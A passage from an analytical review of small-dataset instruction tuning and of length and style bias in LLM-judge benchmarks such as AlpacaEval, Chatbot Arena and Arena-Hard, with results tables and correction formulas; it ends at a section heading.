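The abstract of *Long Is More for Alignment* describes training on 1,000 examples and "no extra preference data". The researchers used none in their own training, but OpenAI had already used preference data to train the models that wrote the examples. DaVinci003 wrote the original Alpaca answers, and GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote them. A model trained to imitate these answers can learn habits that human raters rewarded, even if it isn't trained on preference data itself.

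The rewriting seems to matter more than the choice of examples. Selecting the longest answers raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate only from 2.74% to 3.16%, while rewriting them raised it to 6.00%. In a separate project, reflection-tuning, ChatGPT rewrote all 52,000 Alpaca answers, and a Llama-2-7B model trained on them scored 5.93%. That a thousand examples were enough supports the case for small datasets, but both projects needed a strong teacher. The judge may also favour the teacher's style. Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* warns that GPT-4 and Claude may favour models fine-tuned on their outputs. GPT-3.5-Turbo differs from GPT-4 but comes from the same company and may well write in a similar way.

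*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh et al., 2024) tested how much the choice of teacher model matters, using about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT and several pretrained models. In the preference pipeline, each model first had SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. For the other 90%, GPT-4 chose between the model's own answer and GPT-3.5's, and the model was then trained on these choices with DPO. The alternative was SFT alone, on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. GPT-4 then compared the resulting models' answers with DaVinci003's on AlpacaEval.

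Compared with SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, the preference pipeline raised the win rate by more than 10 points for every pretrained model except LLaMA 7B. But SFT on GPT-4's answers did as well or better in every case. When GPT-4 both wrote the SFT answers and supplied the preferences, the preference step added little or nothing. Sharma and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback came from using a weaker model for the SFT answers than for the preferences.

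For Mistral-7B, DPO added 14.4 points, while a stronger teacher added about 20. PPO added at most 3.4 points, though the researchers suspect that their small computing budget limited its gains. They also found that SFT on 10% of the prompts, about 4,600 examples, was nearly as good as SFT on all of them.

They illustrate one possible reason with a toy problem in which a model chooses among 100 actions of differing quality. The teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. The student learns a reward function r from preferences between its own choices, and its new probability of choosing action a is

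π(a) ∝ πₛ(a) · exp(r(a)/β),

where πₛ is its original probability and β controls how far it may move. An action that the student almost never took stays rare unless its learned reward is very high, and the student has few examples from which to learn that reward. Imitating the teacher gives it good actions directly. Preference training could still come out ahead if the student sometimes produced answers better than the teacher's.

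The main experiment used GPT-4 as both the teacher and the judge, which weakens the design. The researchers used one model for both the preferences and the final judgments to give the preference pipeline its best chance, but a judge biased towards its own style would also favour a model trained to imitate it. They found much the same pattern with Claude in both roles, but that test has the same weakness. Human judges, or a judge from a third company, would have made the result more convincing.

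Sharma and colleagues warn against concluding that SFT can also replace human feedback. People may lack the time or knowledge to write excellent answers but still recognise a better answer. A model can therefore learn something from human preferences that it doesn't learn from human demonstrations. When a language model already writes excellent answers, another model can learn much of that ability by training on those answers.

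Meta trained Llama-2-Chat mainly on data from people, first demonstrations and then preferences. LIMA is the closest test in Zhao and colleagues' table of whether 1,000 examples can replace that training, because people wrote nearly all of its answers. Starting from the same pretrained model, and with answers of similar average length, training on LIMA gave a win rate of 2.74% and Meta's training gave 4.96%, a significant difference. Meta also used about 27 times as many demonstrations, so the preference data may not explain the whole difference.

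## Correcting win rates for length and style

Zhao and colleagues' best small-data model scored higher than Llama-2-Chat on AlpacaEval 2.0, but it wrote longer answers, and the scores were not corrected for length. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois and colleagues measured how much a model can gain on this benchmark just by writing more, and proposed a correction that the leaderboard adopted. Chatbot Arena later applied a similar correction to human votes.

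### Asking the same model for more or less detail

Dubois and colleagues ran six models on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts in three ways: with the prompts unchanged, with the added instruction "Answer with as much detail as possible", and with a request for answers that were as concise as possible but still contained everything necessary. The judge compared all the answers with GPT-4 Turbo's answers to the unchanged prompts.

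| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Usual: raw | Usual: corrected | Detailed: raw | Detailed: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
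| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 15.8% | 9.2% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 22.0% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 2.9% | 6.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% with no change to the model. One extra sentence in the prompt raised Claude 2.1 from 15.7% to 24.4%, slightly above GPT-4's 23.6% on the leaderboard. Even if some of the extra detail is useful, a benchmark that ranks models shouldn't depend this much on the prompt's wording.

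After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's range shrank from 41 points to 10, and Mixtral's almost disappeared. The other models improved less. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 went only from 13.8 points to 12.2, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's range grew slightly. Dubois and colleagues report that the spread fell from 25% to 10% on average, but they divide each model's spread by its average win rate, and the correction raised most of those averages, which by itself lowers the result. Odds are a fairer measure when win rates are this low. Asking the June 2023 GPT-4 for detailed rather than concise answers multiplied its odds of winning by 2.9 before the correction and by 1.9 after it. Even after the correction, GPT-3.5 Turbo with detailed answers (22.0%) scored about the same as the June 2023 GPT-4 with concise ones (21.6%).

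### How the regression works

The correction estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. It uses logistic regression, which adds up several terms and converts the sum z into a probability, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). For a given prompt x, the predicted chance that the judge prefers the model's answer is

P(win) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(d/s) + ψγₓ).

The first term, θ, is the model's general advantage over the baseline, and is negative for a weaker model. In the second, d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how strongly length affects the judge's verdicts. The tanh function is nearly a straight line for small gaps but levels off at 1 and −1, so a gap of three standard deviations counts hardly more than a gap of two. In the last term, γₓ is how difficult the prompt is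 for the baseline, and ψ is how strongly that difficulty affects the model's chances.

Dubois and colleagues first estimate γₓ for every prompt from all the models on the leaderboard together. They then fit θ, φ and ψ for each model to the verdicts on that model. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero, calculate the chance of winning on each of the 805 prompts from the two remaining terms, and average the results.

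Ignoring the prompt term, suppose θ is −0.5, φ is 1, and the model's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is 0.762, the sum is 0.262 and the raw win rate is 56.5%. Removing the length term leaves −0.5, which gives a win rate of 37.8%. The model appears to beat the baseline but would clearly lose at equal length. If its answers were one standard deviation shorter instead, its raw win rate would be 22.1%, and the correction would raise it to the same 37.8%.

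This method keeps some useful properties of an ordinary win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and if one model's rate against another is 60%, the other's is 40%. Dividing a win rate by answer length would lose both properties. The regression fits each model separately, so adding a new one to the leaderboard leaves the existing scores unchanged.

### Which models moved

Dubois and colleagues list the top 15 and bottom 5 systems on the leaderboard of March 2024. These eight show the pattern:

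| Model | Average length, characters | Raw | Corrected | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4% | 32.7% | 10 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | 20 |
| Snorkel-Mistral, DPO | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | −8 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | −8 |
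| OpenAssistant Pythia-12B, SFT | 726 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 3 |
| Guanaco-13B, SFT | 1,774 | 3.5% | 3.0% | −12 |

Proprietary models with short answers gained most, and preference-optimised open models with long answers lost most. Dubois and colleagues say this pattern is consistent with open-model developers having exploited the benchmark's length bias. The pattern could also have arisen without anyone targeting the benchmark, since preference training often lengthens answers, as PPO did in AlpacaFarm.

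The correction mostly raises the scores of models that wrote less than the baseline and lowers the scores of those that wrote more. It doesn't favour SFT or RLHF as such. The scores of GPT-4, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, rose sharply, while those of the two SFT models moved in opposite directions.

Guanaco-13B's score fell even though its answers were shorter than the baseline's on average. The regression estimates φ from whether the model won more often on the prompts where it wrote more. A model whose longest answers are rambling or repetitive can have a negative φ, which may be what happened here. Guanaco-13B fell 12 places but lost only half a percentage point, in a part of the leaderboard where many models had similar scores. Guanaco-7B fell seven places, although its rounded score did not change.

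LIMA is not among the 20 systems in that list, so its 62.70% against DaVinci003 has no corrected counterpart there. It would be better to apply the method to Zhou and colleagues' human verdicts. For each of the five rivals, one could fit a version of the regression that allows for ties to the verdicts on their 300 prompts, but this would require the length of each answer, and *LIMA* doesn't report even average lengths. The correction's effect on the comparison between Llama-2-Chat and Zhao and colleagues' best model can't safely be guessed either. Llama-2-Chat wrote less, so one would expect it to benefit more, but φ differs between models and can't be determined from average lengths.

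### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

Dubois and colleagues compared the corrected rankings with Chatbot Arena's to check whether the corrected scores were better and not just less sensitive to length. Across the 38 models on both leaderboards, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. When only these models are ranked, a model's place on AlpacaEval typically differed from its place on Arena by about four before the correction and about two after it.

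This is a real improvement if it holds up. Dubois and colleagues write that the correlation "increases significantly", but the bootstrap p-value for the difference is 0.07, which isn't significant at the usual 5% level. The models ranged from Claude 3 Opus to small early chatbots, so a correlation of 0.98 doesn't show that the benchmark can rank two models of similar quality, such as a small-data model and an RLHF-trained one built on the same pretrained model.

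Arena is also an imperfect standard. Dubois and colleagues call it a silver standard and acknowledge that internet users may pay more attention to surface features than to accuracy. If Arena's voters like long answers too, the correction could bring the GPT-4 judge's ranking closer to theirs without removing the right amount of length bias.

### Length as a sign of quality

A more basic objection is that the regression can't distinguish a judge's bias towards length from a good reason to prefer the longer answer. If a model's answers are longer on subjects where they are better informed, its longer answers will win more often, so φ will be large, and the correction will attribute some of the benefit of being better informed to length. This is largely a matter of definition in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, which treats any effect that passes through length as undesirable, whatever its cause.

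Dubois and colleagues tested a way to exploit the length correction. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where the answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting answers had a raw win rate of only 3.7%. Because the short answers lost and the full-length ones won, a regression with no penalty on large values of φ attributes the losses to length and predicts a corrected win rate of 25.9%. Adding the penalty reduced this to 12.2%, and they report that it makes almost no difference for models that aren't gaming the metric.

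The attack would not have helped GPT-4 on the leaderboard, because every GPT-4 version listed there has a corrected win rate above 30% with its answers intact. But it does show how the regression can go wrong when it extrapolates from very short answers to full-length ones. A model that declines difficult requests in a single line might get some of the same undeserved credit, even if its developers didn't mean to manipulate the score.

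Two simpler corrections that others had suggested did worse overall than the chosen regression, which agrees best with Arena. Averaging the win rate on prompts where the model wrote more with the win rate on prompts where it wrote less gave a correlation of 0.95 with Arena, and the truncation attack raised the score by 40.8 points. Dividing the win rate by a function of the average length difference gave a correlation of 0.96 but was harder to exploit than the regression, with the attack adding 3.6 points instead of 8.5.

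### Separating length from information

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) argues that judges respond to information, which usually increases with length. It divides an answer's quality into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and "information mass", which it measures with conditional entropy. Roughly, this entropy is high when a text contains a lot that a reader couldn't predict from the prompt.

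In one test, Hu and colleagues repeated GPT-4's answer three times. This tripled the length without adding information, and the repeated version won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. The GPT-4 judge therefore doesn't favor every longer answer. When Hu and colleagues asked for detailed answers in a way that didn't reduce quality, the win rate rose along with the measured information.

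They then proposed AdapAlpaca, which matches lengths before the judge sees the answers. GPT-4 wrote five baseline answers to each prompt, one in each length range from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words, and the judge compares each model's answer with the baseline answer in the same range. They also collected human preferences for three kinds of GPT-4 answer, the third of which came from a prompt asking for relevant, logical and richly detailed answers.

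| GPT-4's answers | People, ordinary baseline | GPT-4 judge, raw | GPT-4 judge, length-controlled | People, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Quality prompt | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the correction has "inherent problems" because the length-controlled win rate for the concise answers is 24 points higher than the figure in the first column. That comparison seems unfair, since the correction estimates preferences at equal length and the first column records preferences at unequal lengths. The last column is a better standard. The raw win rates differ from it by 11.6 points on average and the length-controlled ones by 5.7, so the correction removes about half of the error, at least for these three sets of answers.

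The regression overcorrects for the third set. People preferred those answers by 59% to 41% when the lengths matched, but the length-controlled win rate is just below 50%. Some of what made the answers better came with their extra length, so the regression removed that too. Matched baselines can also introduce errors. Hu and colleagues warn that forcing an answer into a given length range may change its quality. A baseline model that has to write 900 words about a simple question will probably pad its answer, making it easier to beat.

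The first column also deserves some weight. People preferred GPT-4's ordinary answers to its concise ones 89% of the time, an even stronger preference than the judge's. Someone choosing an assistant will get its answers at their actual length, so the raw human preference may be more useful to that person than an estimate that assumes all assistants write equally long answers. The corrected rate is more useful for finding out whether training improved anything besides length.

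### Preference training at matched length

Hu and colleagues used AdapAlpaca to evaluate DPO on Tülu 2, the family of Llama-2 models whose 7B version appeared in Zhao and colleagues' comparison. Tülu 2's developers released each model both before and after DPO, so differences in pretraining or demonstrations can't explain the results.

| Model size | AlpacaEval: SFT | AlpacaEval: with DPO | Matched length: SFT | Matched length: with DPO |
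|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3.60% | 8.33% | 5.84% | 9.04% |
| 13B | 4.35% | 10.82% | 8.07% | 13.17% |
| 70B | 7.34% | 15.67% | 10.94% | 17.90% |

DPO increased the average answer from roughly 190 words to 275, but it still raised win rates at matched length. Matching lengths reduced the gain from 4.7 points to 3.2 at 7B and from 8.3 to 7.0 at 70B. The reduction is larger when measured in odds. DPO multiplied the odds of winning by 2.3 to 2.7 on ordinary AlpacaEval and by 1.6 to 1.8 at matched length. With 805 prompts, the margin of error on the 7B gain is about 2.6 points if the two win rates are independent, so the 3.2-point gain is only just significant. The larger models' gains are clearer.

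This is some of the best evidence that preference optimisation improves more than length, as far as GPT-4 can judge. But the length matching is rough. A 20-word answer and a 190-word answer fall in the same range, so the DPO answers could still be longer within each range. Tülu 2 also used a large SFT dataset, so the table doesn't show what DPO would add to a model trained on a thousand examples.

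### Style control in Chatbot Arena

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a similar correction for its Chatbot Arena. It added four variables to Arena's Bradley–Terry regression, which measure how the two answers differ in token length and in their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For a feature with values a and b in the two answers, the regression uses (a − b)/(a + b), scaled so that the features are comparable. An extra 20 tokens therefore matters a lot for a 20-token answer and very little for a 500-token one.

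The weight for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally strong and one writes an answer longer by one standard deviation, the length weight gives that answer a 56% chance of winning, equivalent to a lead of about 43 points on Arena's rating scale. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, so most of the apparent appeal of lists seems to come from the length of the answers that contain them.

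These weights confirm that Arena's voters tend to prefer longer answers, which weakens Arena's role as a standard for the AlpacaEval correction. They also changed Arena's own ranking considerably:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
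| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

After the correction, Grok-2 mini fell furthest of the 20 models in LMSYS's table. Both it and GPT-4o mini are smaller versions of other models, and they had ranked near the top partly because of how their answers looked. This fits Gudibande and colleagues' finding that an assistant's style is easier to reproduce than its abilities. On a set of harder prompts, the correction moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second place to a tie for first and GPT-4o mini from fourth to eleventh.

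Unlike AlpacaEval, Arena estimates one length weight for all models together. A single developer can hardly affect that weight by truncating answers, but the method has to assume that length helps every model equally. LMSYS points out that the analysis is observational, a weakness it shares with AlpacaEval and the main one there, and that explaining the reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. LMSYS planned randomised trials to separate the effect of length from that of quality.

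It is hard to change one aspect of style in such a trial without changing others. *Does style matter?* treats length and formatting as separate terms, but *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) argues that asking an assistant to be concise also makes it seem less expert. If so, there may be no simple way to change an answer's length while keeping its content the same.

### Formatting and language-model judges

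Length appears to matter much more than formatting to Arena's voters, but formatting may matter more to language-model judges. Soumik, who tested five newer judges for verbosity bias, also gave them pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown. On the scale he used for length, where 0 means no preference, the preference for markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

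Claude Sonnet 4, one of the five judges, had shown no preference for longer answers, so correcting its verdicts for length would not remove its preference for formatting. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. Two annotators and 30 pairs are too few to measure human preference precisely, but the gap is wide for most of these judges.

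The same problem could affect comparisons of small-data models. Jha and colleagues noticed that their LIMA models wrote more and used more bullet points than the Instruct models. AlpacaEval's correction would adjust for the length, but would adjust for the bullets only as far as they correlate with length. Dubois and colleagues say that one could add a formatting term to their regression, which is essentially what LMSYS did with Arena.

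### The leaderboards in late 2026

AlpacaEval remains in use but is no longer being developed. The page *tatsu-lab/alpaca_eval* on beam, a site that tracks software projects, lists the code as stale, with no changes for about a year. Researchers still report length-controlled scores, and Wizwand, which collects published results, lists one of 84.3% for Qwen 3 VL 32B Instruct. According to Tatsu Lab, the baseline and the judge are both the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo. The judge is older, and probably weaker, than many of the models it compares. AlpacaEval was once too hard to separate models at the level of Llama-2-Chat, and it is now becoming too easy for strong ones.

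Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark made from difficult requests by Arena users, also has newer alternatives. About a third of Arena's prompts count as hard. In November 2025, Arena added an Expert category for the most demanding 5.5% (Arena, *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). In July 2026, it added AutoEvals, which ranks models with reward models based on millions of users' preferences (Arena, *Product Changelog*, 2026). These reward models will presumably learn users' preference for longer answers too, unless Arena corrects for it.

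Arena has grown much larger, and in June 2026 it reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. It publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. In August 2025 it made the ranking without style control the default for search, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. This implies that the ranking with style control was the default for chat.

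Only 26 points separated first and tenth place in the text ranking for November 16–22, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and Claude Opus 4.7 was tenth with 1,501. A lead of that size corresponds to winning about 54% of decided votes. IT之家 doesn't specify whether these scores are style-controlled. If length still affects voters as it did in 2024, an answer one standard deviation longer would gain more than 26 points, so the choice of ranking matters a good deal.

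Arena has continued to add corrections. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended style control to emoji and emotional tone. In spring 2026 Arena started turning some ordinary chats with one model into comparisons between two, and found two new biases in the resulting votes. Users favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression.

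Corrections for length and style can adjust only for features that someone has thought to measure. Training a model directly on human preferences can give it appealing habits that don't show up in counts of words, headers or emoji. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 Maverick was a version customised "to optimize for human preference" (Willison, 2025). In response, Arena changed its policies and added the publicly released version to the site.

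None of these corrections accounts for whether an answer is true. Since July 2026, Arena has offered a separate ranking that combines users' preferences with the accuracy of the claims in each answer, but users have to select it (*How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, 2026). Arena found only a weak positive correlation between the preference and accuracy scores and called them "largely orthogonal". It also warns that accuracy alone would be a poor measure, since a model that refuses to give any information makes no factual mistakes.

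## Scoring by answer key instead of by judge

Win rates corrected for length and style still depend on a judge. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compared a language-model judge's scores with results on tests that have an answer key. Test scores were higher with larger SFT datasets, but the judge's scores didn't follow this pattern. Preference optimisation raised the judge's scores a lot and the test scores very little.

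### Arena-Hard and SOS-Bench

The judged benchmark was Arena-Hard, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 500 prompts with those of a baseline, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then chooses one of five verdicts, ranging from "significantly better" for one assistant to "significantly better" for the other, with a tie in the middle. It judges each pair of answers in both orders, which gives 1,000 verdicts per model, and a Bradley–Terry fit converts these into a win rate against the baseline. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports 98.6% agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings, at $20 per model.

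Feuer and colleagues found a looser match among eight leading models. Arena-Hard's scores correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's, but at only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, which are both collections of tests with answer keys. LiveBench and HELM correlated at 0.94 with each other. With only eight models, these correlations are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the 0.40 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9.

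SOS-Bench, short for "Substance Outweighs Style", is a larger test that combines 19 existing benchmarks, with 152,380 questions in total. It has three scores, for world knowledge (which includes mathematics, coding and reasoning), instruction following and safety. Using an answer key removes the judge, but someone still has to decide which tests matter. The averages seem to be weighted by the number of questions. If so, BBQ, a test of social bias, makes up 45% of the safety score. Another safety test, WMDP, gives credit for wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, so a model that knows less can get a higher safety score.

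### What raised and lowered the judge's score

In one experiment, Feuer and colleagues had the judge rate each pair of answers on five criteria before giving an overall verdict. Most of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B, but they ranged from a 125-million-parameter model to GPT-4. The table gives each criterion's correlation with the overall score, averaged over four judges.

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
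|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges put style ahead of other criteria. The correlations alone don't establish this, because good qualities tend to go together when models are so unequal. The judge may also have failed to separate the criteria, which would make its "style" rating little more than a general impression. In an analysis of 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o, the ratings for style, completeness and correctness all depended about equally on one common factor.

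The winning model's answers suggest the same. Under the judge's instructions, answers should have a varied, conversational style and avoid long lists, generic introductions and pat summaries. In the published example, the top-scoring model's answer opens with "What a fantastic idea!", continues with a series of headings and lists, and ends by wishing the user luck, a style that a judge following the instructions should have marked down.

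A second experiment is better evidence because Feuer and colleagues changed the answers themselves. They altered one aspect of all the top model's answers at a time and had GPT-4o mini judge them again.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Shortened as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A model that started with a score of 40 would drop to about 35 if every answer contained an error, and to less than 2 if every answer were sarcastic. But the changes weren't equally strong. In the published example, the error is a single sentence advising the user not to normalise the data, in a long answer about building a chatbot. The sarcasm runs through the whole answer, and the rewriting prompt specified a tone as rude and jeering as possible, which most people would dislike too. Shortening an answer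 also removes useful detail, so part of the 63% loss may be justified.

The 13% is still worrying. GPT-4o mini either missed many of the errors or noticed them and gave them little weight, and a judge of factual answers should do neither. Human raters often miss factual errors too, so replacing the model with crowd workers wouldn't necessarily help. But the judge didn't reward every superficial addition. When Feuer and colleagues padded another model's answers with references, that model's score fell by almost half, and the judge often called the citations unnecessary.

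### Larger training sets

Feuer and colleagues then compared versions of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on different SFT datasets. Models trained on larger datasets generally scored higher on all three parts of SOS-Bench, especially instruction following. Dataset size predicted the scores better than curation method did. Adding models based on Mistral-7B gave similar but weaker trends. Arena-Hard was the only measure that didn't follow this pattern.

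They present this as contrary to what Zhou and colleagues found with LIMA. An appendix lists LIMA among the methods the paper refers to, but none of the tables includes a score for a model trained on it. The smallest dataset whose size they state, Tulu-Human, has 106,000 examples. A trend among datasets with hundreds of thousands or millions of examples can't show how well a thousand carefully chosen ones would do.

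A large dataset also isn't enough by itself. A model trained on MetaMath, a set of 400,000 mathematics examples, scored 3.3% on the mathematics tests, while the one trained on Tulu-Human's general examples scored 3.5%. Feuer and colleagues attribute such results to the narrow range of prompts in specialist datasets. Harada and colleagues found that a training dataset's perplexity often predicted its benefit better than its surface similarity to the test did.

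### What DPO added

Preference optimisation had nearly the opposite effect from adding more SFT data. Feuer and colleagues took models trained on three SFT datasets and trained each further with DPO on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset.

| Model | SFT examples | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, SFT | 330,000 | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
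| Tulu, with DPO | 330,000 | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| UltraChat, SFT | 200,000 | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat, with DPO | 200,000 | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |
| Magpie, SFT | 450,000 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie, with DPO | 450,000 | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |

Even before DPO, the judge ranked the three SFT models, from best to worst, as Magpie, UltraChat and Tulu, the reverse of their order on tests of instruction following and safety. In *LIMIT*, GPT-4's preferences and benchmark scores conflicted in much the same way. Magpie had the most SFT examples but the worst instruction-following and safety scores, so these three models are exceptions to the rule that more data is better.

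DPO nearly tripled the Tulu model's Arena-Hard score, while none of its other scores moved by more than a point. Someone who saw only the win rate would think the model had become much better. Knowledge scores fell slightly in all three cases, by more than each score's margin of error of about half a point. The changes in instruction-following scores were all within the margins of about 3.5 points.

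The Magpie case is more favourable to DPO. Safety rose by 5.0 points, far more than chance would explain, so preference training did improve something the judge hadn't measured. But Magpie's SFT model had the lowest safety score of the three, and DPO only brought it up to the level of the others. On Arena-Hard, DPO multiplied the odds of winning by about 3.1 for both Magpie and Tulu, although Magpie's score rose by 22.8 points and Tulu's by 8.1.

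The UltraChat figures are less reliable. In an appendix comparing preference methods, an SFT model with otherwise identical benchmark scores has 4.36 on Arena-Hard instead of 9.2, and the DPO version's safety score is 46.8 instead of 48.5. Depending on which table is right, DPO either slightly raised safety or slightly lowered it. All five preference methods in the appendix more than doubled the Arena-Hard score, but none improved every other measure. One of them, IPO, had the highest Arena-Hard score (15.7) and the lowest scores for knowledge and instruction following.

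The preference experiments used only 8-billion-parameter models and one preference dataset, and they did not test RLHF with a separate reward model. UltraFeedback's ratings came from GPT-4, so DPO may have trained the models to match the preferences of a model closely related to the judge. More or better human feedback might have improved the other scores too. SOS-Bench also doesn't measure everything people want from an assistant, so some of the gain on Arena-Hard may reflect real improvements.

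Still, win rates can overstate the capability of either a small-data model or an RLHF-trained one. If preference training can triple a model's odds of winning without making it more knowledgeable, a small-data model that loses to an RLHF-trained one isn't necessarily less capable.

### Wrong answers that won

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* tests LIMA's training data directly. It compares a copy of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on the 1,000 LIMA examples with copies each fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a specific task. The tasks were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SubQA, whose questions require combining two facts. The study scored the answers for accuracy, then had GPT-4o compare them using the prompt from the LIMA study.

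| Test | Accuracy: LIMA | Accuracy: task data | LIMA wins | Task model wins | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% | 14.2% |
| SubQA | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% | 23% |

On GSM8K, the task model was right three times as often as the LIMA model but won almost no comparisons against it. The task model was right and the LIMA model wrong on at least 46.5 − 14.7 = 31.8% of the problems, but the LIMA model failed to win on only 15.6%. GPT-4o therefore chose the LIMA model's wrong answer over a correct one on at least 31.8 − 15.6 = 16.2% of the problems, or about one in six.

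The wording of the prompt probably contributed, since it doesn't mention accuracy. The task model had also learned GSM8K's unusual format, a terse series of questions and calculations followed by a row of symbols and the final number. A person who didn't check the result might well find the LIMA model's explanation easier to read. On SubQA, GPT-4o preferred the more accurate model, so its preferences don't conflict with accuracy on every task.

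The better mathematics model also had only 1,000 examples, so a small dataset can be useful, but the examples had to be of mathematics. LIMA's data taught the model to explain things like a helpful assistant but didn't bring out much of its mathematical ability.

More examples kept helping. The researchers fitted their accuracy results with a power law,

P = a · D^(1/b),

where P is the percentage of correct answers, D is the number of training examples, and a and b depend on the model and the task. For Llama 3 8B on mathematics, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66, which gives about 35% with 100 examples, 48% with 1,000 and 62% with the full 7,500. Each tenfold increase in data raises accuracy by about a third of its previous value. With Dolly, a general instruction dataset, b is 21.12, and a tenfold increase raises the same model's instruction-following score by only about an eighth.

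The coefficients also support one part of the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. By the same formula, Llama 2 7B would get about 22% of the mathematics problems right after training on all 7,500 examples, less than Llama 3 8B after 100. The newer model's pretraining mattered far more than the extra fine-tuning data. However, the curves are based on only a few dataset sizes, and a power law can't continue forever because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Larger datasets also meant more training steps, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

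GPT-4o classified the mistakes in the wrong answers, and its classifications are the evidence that format stops improving after about 100 examples while reasoning keeps improving. Across training sizes, total mistakes in mathematics tracked reasoning errors (r² = 0.98) slightly more closely than format errors (r² = 0.93), but with so few sizes, that difference is too small to mean much. The continued fall in reasoning errors is stronger evidence that fine-tuning taught the model more than a format, or at least taught it to use its abilities more reliably.

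To test whether fine-tuning can add knowledge, the researchers also wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ended. When the prompt included the relevant event, a model already trained on multi-step questions answered 71% of the two-step questions correctly, compared with 48% for a LIMA-trained model and 34% for the pretrained one. All of these experiments used SFT, so they don't show what RLHF would have added.

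### A thousand reasoning examples

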